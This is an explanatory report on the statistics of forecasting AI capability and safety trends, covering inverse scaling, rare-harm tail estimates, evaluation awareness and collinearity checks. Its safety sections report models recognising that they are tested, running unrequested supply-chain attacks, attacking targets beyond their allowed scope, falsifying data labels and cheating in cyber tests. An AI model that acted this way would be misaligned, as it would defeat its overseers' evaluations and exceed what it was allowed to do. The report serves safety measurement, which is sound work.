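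Forecasting the factors instead of the benchmarks also assumes that the correlations used to set the weights in one group of models will hold in later models. A new training method can change those correlations, as the comparison of base and chat models showed for capability. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of toxic ones. A forecast that assumed a fixed trade-off between strictness and helpfulness would have ruled out that combination.

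## Safety trends across model generations

A forecast of the next model generation's safety assumes that the trend among existing models will continue, but some trends in safety metrics have reversed in larger models.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The best-known reversals involve tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for examples of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won third prizes and none won a higher one. The contest tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with training compute ranging from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not tailor questions to them.

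One winning task, Memo Trap, asks a model to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models seem to rely more on memorised text and less on the instruction. In other winning tasks, models may imitate errors in their training text, solve an easier problem that resembles the real one, or follow misleading examples in the prompt.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 4.5 times as many as any model in the contest. With PaLM included, only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance on six others fell and then rose with scale, forming a U shape, and performance on one improved. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made performance on the four inverse-scaling tasks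 U-shaped or flat.

Even after the upward turn, the largest model did no better than the smallest on several of the tasks. All six upward turns depend on the same model, PaLM 540B, so they are far from six independent observations. Trends can also turn for the worse. On Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model ignores instructions inserted into its input, some models first improved with scale and then declined.

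These experiments are now several generations old. Later results are mixed:

- On TruthfulQA, early tests found that larger models repeated more popular misconceptions, as *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) recounts. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, by contrast, scores rose with capability. Those models also had conversational training, so scale alone may not explain the change.
- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The smaller models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the larger ones 41.5%. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the analysis picked the problems for the small models' advantage.

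### Why smaller models could not reveal the turn

Wei and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a U-shape arises when a question contains an easy "distractor" task as well as the true one. In their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task and answer wrongly, and large models do the true task.

A simple formula for questions with two possible answers shows what this implies for a forecast. Let D be the probability that a model can do the distractor task and T the probability that it can do the true one. Then

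accuracy = T + (1 − T)·(1 − D)/2.

Suppose D = sigmoid(1.5·(x − 21.5)) and T = sigmoid(1.5·(x − 25)), where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The table compares this case with one in which no model learns the true task (T = 0). The last column gives the values of a straight line fitted to the first four accuracies in the second column.

| Training compute | Accuracy, true task learned (%) | Accuracy, true task never learned (%) | Straight-line fit (%) |
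|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 48.9 | 48.9 | 52.3 |
| 10²⁰ | 45.3 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| 10²¹ | 34.1 | 34.0 | 31.0 |
| 10²² | 17.0 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| 10²³ | 9.3 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 19.2 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 50.1 | 0.3 | −11.8 |

The two cases differ by at most 1 point up to 10²² operations. With 300 questions, the contest's minimum, a 17% score has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the smaller models' scores are too noisy to distinguish the cases. These scores therefore only weakly constrain the scale at which models learn the true task, yet accuracy at 10²⁵ operations is either 50% or almost zero depending on that scale.

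A straight line cannot fit a trend that reverses. Adding a squared term would not help, because the decline gets steeper over the first four rows and the fitted curve would fall even faster. The line predicts the accuracy at 10²³ almost perfectly, just before the trend reverses.

### Forecasting rare harms from the upper tail

Another kind of safety forecast extrapolates to heavier use of the same model. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, while users send it billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from the test queries that came closest to causing a failure.

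For each query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This provides more information than a single answer, because a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts is riskier than one that fails once in a billion, even if both look safe when tried once. The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S runs from 1% down to 0.1%.
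3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
4. To forecast the highest risk among n queries, set S = 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Combining the two formulas in step 4 gives a power law, −ln p(n) = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a). The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, ln S is nearly linear far enough into the upper tail.

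Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. When n grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the base-10 logarithm of p shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in n shrinks it by another third, so the predicted highest p is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

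Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation by a factor of 10 to 900. They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes all the queries' scores follow a bell curve. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
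| Highest risk of a specific harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest risk of choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 on the logarithmic scale is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so a few very poor forecasts must account for much of the average. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The errors for multiple-choice questions are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high, which leaves little room for error on a logarithmic scale.

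### Correlated queries and a different mix of users

Even with ideal data and the best estimator, a slope estimated from ten independent scores has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. In the example above, with the one-in-1,000 value held fixed, the forecast for 100,000 queries falls from 1.7% to 0.5% if risk grows 32% more slowly, and rises to 4.2% if it grows 32% faster.

Correlation makes the slope less certain. If the ten highest scores come from five pairs of near-identical queries, they provide only five independent values, and the standard error rises to about 45%. Correlation among users' queries lowers the highest risk. If 100,000 queries consist of 10,000 distinct ones, each sent ten times, the highest risk is that of 10,000 queries, about 0.2% instead of 1.7%. The probability of seeing at least one harmful output does not fall in the same way, because repeating a query still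 gives a rare failure more chances to occur.

A change in the mix of users can make the forecast far too low. If risky queries become ten times as common at every level of risk, 100,000 queries are as dangerous as a million from the old mix, and the expected maximum rises from 1.7% to 6.5%. A new group of users might also send queries unlike any in the test set, and no fit to the old queries could estimate their risk.

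Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution and did not study shifts between the two. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make the test set representative, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolations cover only about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six. Each fit describes one model, so a developer would have to repeat the fit for the next model.

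### Models that recognise a test

Every safety trend assumes that models behave in tests as they would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research on how often models' written reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. The rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning effort, and 50.6% for Astra at maximum effort.

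If a model recognises a share e of tests, its measured rate of bad behaviour is

e·r₁ + (1 − e)·r₀,

where r₁ is the rate when it recognises the test and r₀ the rate when it does not. Suppose r₁ is zero and r₀ stays at 10%. An increase in e from 27.7% to 41.1% then lowers the measured rate from 7.2% to 5.9%. A trend line would show safety improving by almost a fifth, although behaviour outside recognised tests had not changed.

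Awareness can also raise the measured rate. In AISI's simulated tests, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task and often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, r₁ is higher than r₀ and the test overstates the danger.

Some changes are too large for a modest rise in awareness to explain. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If the two models had the same r₀, and r₁ were zero, Astra would have to recognise the test in at least 99.5% of runs. That is far above the rate at which it mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol. Because of evaluation awareness and the short testing period,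 Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment.

An analyst correcting a forecast for evaluation awareness would need to forecast that awareness too. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from four families. It excluded Qwen models because their results were anomalous.

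*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such regularity within Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2. It measured how well a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal activity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. A trend across several families can therefore coexist with opposite trends within them. However, this tests the regularity on other families, not on later models.

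The choice of test questions can also create a trend. OpenAI measured jailbreak resistance using attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, and it notes that those models should therefore be expected to score lower. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of attacks, independently. If the benchmark keeps only the attacks that defeated the first model, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

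### Two models cannot determine a trend

AISI measured how often OpenAI's models completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and all targets were simulated.

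The difference between the two models on this test is probably real. The percentages match 3 and 14 out of 48, so AISI may have used 48 runs per model. In that case, the 95% intervals are about 2% to 17% for Sol and 18% to 43% for Astra. More runs would narrow these intervals but would not show what the next model will do.

A line fitted to two points passes through both exactly, so there is no way to estimate how much individual models scatter around the trend or to calculate a standard error for the slope. Two points also give no basis for choosing one type of curve over another. Counting each model as one step, a straight line predicts 52% for the next model, a straight line on the log-odds scale predicts 72%, and multiplying by the same factor again gives 135%, which is impossible.

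AISI also tested GPT-5.5, which completed no attacks. With this third point, the best-fitting line rises by 14.6 percentage points per model and predicts 41% for the next one, while a parabola through all three points predicts 69%. The line now has one residual degree of freedom, and the standard 95% interval for its slope is −46 to +76 points per model.

Differences in the test can affect results as much as differences between models. In earlier AISI results in the system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A trend that combined results from different instructions could therefore rise or fall without any change in the models.

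The rate of completed attacks also depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, on a hardened simulated network, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run. A weaker model might attempt as many unrequested attacks but complete fewer of them. Separate trends for attempts and success rates would be easier to interpret, since attempts reflect the model's behaviour and success rates reflect its capability.

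Other tests of the same two models show the opposite trend. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two sets of results can both be right, because the tests measure different behaviours. But a forecast of "misalignment" in the next model, extrapolated from Sol and Astra, would rise or fall depending on which test the analyst chose.

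Counting events instead of runs can make such data seem to contain more independent evidence than they do. When AISI reviewed 122 runs after a security incident, it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, all in the same 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

Improvements in safeguards pose the same problem. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Another 40-fold increase would raise it to more than a week, but a single comparison cannot show whether the next generation will improve by that factor or at all.

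AISI's data on cheating in cybersecurity tests show that a two-point trend can fail at the next model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A line through those two rates predicts 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the measured rate was 12.6%.

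## Checking a fit before extrapolating it

An analyst can check for many of these weaknesses before making a forecast. The first step is to write down the predictor values of the new model, because the same fit can be reliable for one new model and useless for another. Checks 1 and 2 in the table need only the predictors, so the analyst can run them before any scores have been collected.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
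|---|---|---|
| 1. Plot each pair of predictors, marking the families and the new model | Gaps, unusual combinations, a sample dominated by one developer | Any influence that has no column in the table |
| 2. Compute eigenvalues, variance inflation factors and leverage | Coefficients and forecasts that the data barely constrain | A wrong formula, related models |
| 3. Refit without each model family in turn | A result that depends on one developer | Errors that all families share |
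| 4. Resample whole families | Error bars that are too narrow because related models count as independent | Links between families |
| 5. Hold out the largest models and the newest ones | Curves that bend, and trends that changed before the newest model | Later changes |
| 6. Compare near-optimal fits and rival formulas | Forecasts that depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good curves | Assumptions that all the formulas share |
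| 7. Compare the forecast errors with those of a simple baseline | A formula that adds nothing to a crude guess | Changes that would defeat both |

### Condition indexes and their cut-offs

Plots work for two or three predictors. For larger tables, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed a standard test in 1980. It gives each direction in the data a condition index, which is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to that direction's eigenvalue. The highest index is the condition number in its square-root form. *colldiag*, Hendrickx's manual for a program that runs the test, gives the usual cut-offs. An index of 30 or more suggests a problem, and the affected coefficients are those with at least 50% of their variance associated with that direction.

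In the earlier example of 30 models whose size and data correlate at 0.99, the highest index is 14, so the sample passes the test even though its variance inflation factor is 50 and the common limit is 10. The weak direction accounts for 99.5% of the variance of both coefficients. According to the manual of the statistics program SAS, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch also suggested that weak dependencies may start to affect the estimates at an index of about 10, which is below this sample's 14.

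Callaghan and Chen (2008), in *Revisiting the Collinear Data Problem*, warn that the cut-offs for condition indexes do not work like a significance level, and they advise looking for gaps in the sequence of indexes. In their example with 13 predictors, the five highest indexes are 138, 78, 34, 29 and 19, and they treat 29 as a warning too because of the gap below it. The weakest direction accounts for 75% of the variance of one coefficient, yet that coefficient still differs significantly from zero.

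The index also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. *Condition indexes and variance decompositions for diagnosing collinearity in linear model analysis* (Liao and Valliant, 2012) describes a long dispute over whether to subtract each predictor's mean first. Suppose the only predictor is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Without subtracting the mean, the highest index is 29, because the predictor is almost a multiple of the intercept's column of ones. Counting parameters in billions lowers the mean to 1 and the index to 3.2 but doesn't change any forecast.

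### Why a fixed limit on the inflation factor misleads

Many analysts reject a fit if a variance inflation factor exceeds 10, and some use a limit of 4. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, objects that collinearity is only one of several influences on a coefficient's variance, which is

σ²/((1 − R²)·Σx²).

Here σ² is the noise variance, 1/(1 − R²) is the inflation factor, and Σx² is the predictor's sum of squared deviations from its mean, which grows with sample size. Low noise or a large sample can outweigh strong collinearity, as O'Brien's three hypothetical fits show. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error.

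| Variance inflation factor | Variance in the outcome explained | Sample size | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40% | 100 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 90% | 397 | 3.67 |
| 40 | 95% | 1,585 | 7.35 |

The fit with the worst collinearity gives the most precise coefficient, so a high variance inflation factor (VIF) doesn't always mean an imprecise estimate. Collinearity can also be a problem when the VIF is low. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For? (2025)* finds no valid logical basis for dismissing concerns about collinearity just because VIFs fall below a threshold. In the two-predictor example, a correlation of 0.9 gives a VIF of only 5.3, but the standard error at (2, 0) is twice as large as with uncorrelated predictors.

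These limits also concern coefficients, while a forecaster needs the error of a prediction.

### When the correlation changes

Dormann and colleagues simulated 4,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 predictors. Twenty of the predictors formed four clusters of five correlated predictors, and the last was unrelated to the rest. The outcome followed one of five formulas, ranging from a straight line in one predictor to curves with an interaction. The team used 23 methods to fit each data set and tested the fits on new data in which the correlations were the same, stronger, weaker, weaker only at high values, or absent.

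When the correlations between predictors stayed the same in the new data, most methods predicted well however collinear the data were, and modest changes did little harm. When the correlations disappeared or weakened only at high values, errors rose substantially and varied much more, especially for fits to strongly collinear data. Most methods worked when the condition number, in its square-root form, was below 10, but a limit of 30 was too high for most of them.

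In the hardest tests, the best methods included ridge regression (explained below) and a much cruder rule that keeps only the better predictor from any pair that correlates above 0.7. Regression on principal components did no better than ordinary regression under strong collinearity. When the team supplied the correct formula and estimated only its coefficients, the predictions stayed nearly perfect in every test.

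The crude rule probably works less well for AI models than it did in the simulation. In four of the simulation's five formulas, only one predictor per cluster affected the outcome, so dropping the others lost nothing. Model size and training data both affect loss, so dropping either would discard useful information. The simulation also had far more cases than most tables of AI models, and nobody knows the correct formula for a benchmark score. Dormann and colleagues advise checking collinearity in the new data as well as the old.

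### Leverage

A single new model has no correlation to check, but it has a leverage, which measures how far it lies from the fitted data. Leverage takes the correlations among predictors into account. If x is the column (1, x₁, x₂) for the new model, its leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

For a model with leverage h, the standard error of the mean prediction is σ√h, and that of a single new score is σ√(1 + h). The average leverage of the fitted models is the number of coefficients divided by the number of models, here 3/30 or 0.1, and no fitted model has leverage above 1.

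In the example, the point (2, 2) has a leverage of 0.17 and (2, 0) has a leverage of 6.7. At (2, 0), uncertainty about the plane adds 6.7 times as much variance to the forecast as the noise in one score does. A forecast for a new model is an extrapolation if that model has a higher leverage than every fitted model. For a curved formula, an analyst can do the same calculation near the best fit by replacing the predictors with the derivatives of the forecast with respect to the coefficients.

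Leverage is only as good as the choice of predictors. Suppose a new generation gains capability through post-training or longer reasoning, without more pre-training compute. There are several possibilities:

- **The table has no column for these methods.** A new model at (1, 1) has a leverage of 0.07, which looks safer than average. The standard error for its score is 2.1 points. If the new methods add 15 points, the forecast misses by seven standard errors.
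- **The table has such a column, and it rose with pre-training compute in older models.** Let x₁ be pre-training compute and x₂ the compute spent on post-training and reasoning, again with a correlation of 0.99. A new model with average pre-training compute and much more of the other kind lies at (0, 2). Its leverage is 6.7, so the check works.
- **No older model used the methods.** The column is zero for every fitted model, XᵀX has no inverse, and no coefficient exists for the new effect.
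- **One older model used them.** With a yes/no column for the methods, the estimated effect rests entirely on that model's score. A new model with the same other predictors has a leverage of 1.

Leaving out such methods can matter a great deal. Since September 2024, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more than twice as fast as models without reasoning have.

### Leaving out and resampling families

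Leverage and the inflation factor assume that models are independent. Liao and Valliant describe the same problem in surveys, where the usual diagnostics give wrong variances when respondents come from the same cluster. Refitting without each family in turn shows whether one developer determines the result. In the agent-safety data described earlier, removing a single developer's models could change the sign of a correlation.

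Resampling by family turns this dependence into an error bar. The ordinary bootstrap draws single models, so a resample usually still contains close relatives of every model it omits. The family version has four steps:

1. Draw as many families as the sample contains, returning each family after drawing it.
2. Include every model from each drawn family, twice if the family came up twice.
3. Refit everything, including any principal components, and record the forecast for the new model.
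4. Repeat this a few thousand times and measure the spread of the forecasts.

In the earlier sample of 100 models in ten families, with a correlation of 0.6 within families, the true standard error of the average is 0.25σ. Resampling single models gives about 0.10σ, while resampling families gives about 0.24σ. Resampling families requires a reasonable number of them, because with only three, one resample in nine consists of a single family drawn three times.

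The analyst also has to decide what counts as a family. If two developers fine-tune the same base model, their models belong to the same family. Resampling cannot correct for methods that spread across the whole industry, because every resample contains models that use them.

### Held-out models, rival formulas and baselines

The largest models in a table are usually also the newest. If a fit fails on them in a hold-out test, the analyst can't tell whether the curve bends at large scale or newer training methods changed it. The analyst can separate these explanations by testing the fit on large models from the old period, which isolates scale, and on small models from the new period, which isolates date. If the model to be predicted will have an unusual combination of predictor values, holding out the highest-leverage models in the fit is a useful third test.

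If the forecast concerns a new developer, the analyst should exclude models related to the held-out ones from the fit. The analyst also has to recalculate capability scores and principal components without the held-out models. If the analyst tries many formulas and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, that error is no longer a fair test, because some formula will do well by luck.

Comparing near-optimal fits is useful for curved formulas, where very different parameter values can fit the data equally well. For a plane fitted by least squares, the comparison adds no information beyond the leverage h. If the noise variance σ² is known, every plane whose sum of squared residuals is within 3.84σ² of the minimum gives a prediction within 1.96σ√h of the best fit's, which is the usual 95% interval.

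Different formulas can give different forecasts even in the simple example. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are both 3. The true score at (2, 0) is then 6 points above average, but a formula with size alone forecasts about 12 points above average, and a formula with data alone forecasts 0. A 5% significance test on the 30 models would reject either formula only about one time in five.

The last check is whether the fit beats a crude forecast, such as the latest model's score or a line through one predictor. Kricheli and colleagues cite DataDecide, a study in which eight scaling-law variants fitted at 100 tokens per parameter failed to beat a naive baseline that used results from a single scale. With only a few test models, either method can be more accurate by chance.

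### Cheap remedies and the assumptions they add

When the checks reveal a weak direction, ridge regression is one of the cheapest responses. It penalises large coefficients by minimizing the sum of squared residuals plus λ(b₁² + b₂²). With standardised predictors and scores measured from their mean, the solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix, y lists the scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge multiplies the estimate along each direction by d/(d + λ), where d is that direction's eigenvalue of XᵀX. In the example, d is 59.7 for the sum of the coefficients and 0.3 for their difference. With λ = 3, ridge keeps 95% of the estimated sum but only 9% of the estimated difference.

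This lowers the standard error of b₁ from 2.59 to 0.29 but biases the coefficients towards being equal. The table shows the result at (2, 0) for three ways of dividing the same total effect. Scores are in points above the average model, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error of the predicted mean.

| True b₁ and b₂ | True score | Average ridge forecast | Typical error, ridge | Typical error, least squares |
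|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 5 and 1 | 10 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 and 0 | 12 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Ridge does very well if size and data matter equally, but worse than least squares if only size matters. Its standard error is 0.7 points in all three cases because that figure leaves out the bias. Choosing λ by cross-validation on the old models does not solve this, since their scores hardly depend on how the effect is split between size and data.

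Using fewer parameters is just as cheap. But if an analyst drops the data column, the coefficient on size no longer describes the effect of size at fixed data, as O'Brien warns. It describes the two rising together. That is enough for a forecast along the old trend. For runs at one fixed ratio k of data to size, Kricheli and colleagues reduce the Chinchilla law to

L = ψ·N^(−α) + E,

where ψ combines the effects of size and data, and both exponents equal α. The runs can determine ψ much better than A and B separately, but the formula applies only at that ratio.

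Averaging several models' forecasts takes a little more work and helps when their errors differ. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 6 points and their errors correlate at 0.8, their average has a typical error of 5.7. In the example, averaging the size-only and data-only formulas gives a forecast of about 6 points at (2, 0), whichever row of the table is true. Like ridge, the average splits the effect evenly between size and data. The range of the two forecasts, from zero to 12, better shows how uncertain the data leave the result.

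### New runs that break the correlation

Training new models costs more but adds the missing information. Suppose a developer with the 30 existing models trains two more: a fairly large model with little data, at (1, −1), and a fairly small model with a lot of data, at (−1, 1). If the noise is the same and the plane is correct, the standard error at (2, 0) falls from 5.2 to 1.5 points. Reaching 1.5 points with models like the original 30 would take about 350 more.

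Kricheli and colleagues found a similar advantage in models of 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs with varied ratios of data to model size predicted held-out models better than fits to runs restricted to twelve fixed ratios. The experiments covered four scaling laws and five text collections, but all the models were small and shared one architecture and training recipe.

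Before training anything, a developer can check the planned tokens-per-parameter ratios by calculating the variance of k^(−β) across the ratios k, with β taken from earlier work, and comparing it with a minimum. Kricheli and colleagues applied this check to 24 published sets of runs, aiming for a condition number of at most 100 for A and B, and 13 sets failed. One set with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 had 47% of the required variance, while the Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, had more than five times as much. Most of the sets that failed were within a factor of four of the target condition number, so their fits are still useful but leave the split between size and data uncertain.

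Analysts who rely on public models cannot choose the training runs, but they can look for existing models with unusual combinations of size and data. Each such model constrains the fit more than another model on the main trend would.

### Changes that have left no trace

The checks above can't predict the effect of a future training method, because they are all calculations on today's table of models and scores. If developers adopt a method next year that raises every new model's score by 15 points, today's table is the same as it would be if they didn't, and so are the results of the checks. Ridge regression, simpler formulas and averaging have the same limit because they use the same table. New runs with today's methods would add rows to the table, but those rows wouldn't provide information about a method nobody has used.

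Past hold-out tests can show how large the errors were when methods changed, as they did when reasoning models arrived, but they cannot predict when methods will change next. An early warning has to come from outside the table, such as a developer's report that it has changed how it trains its models.
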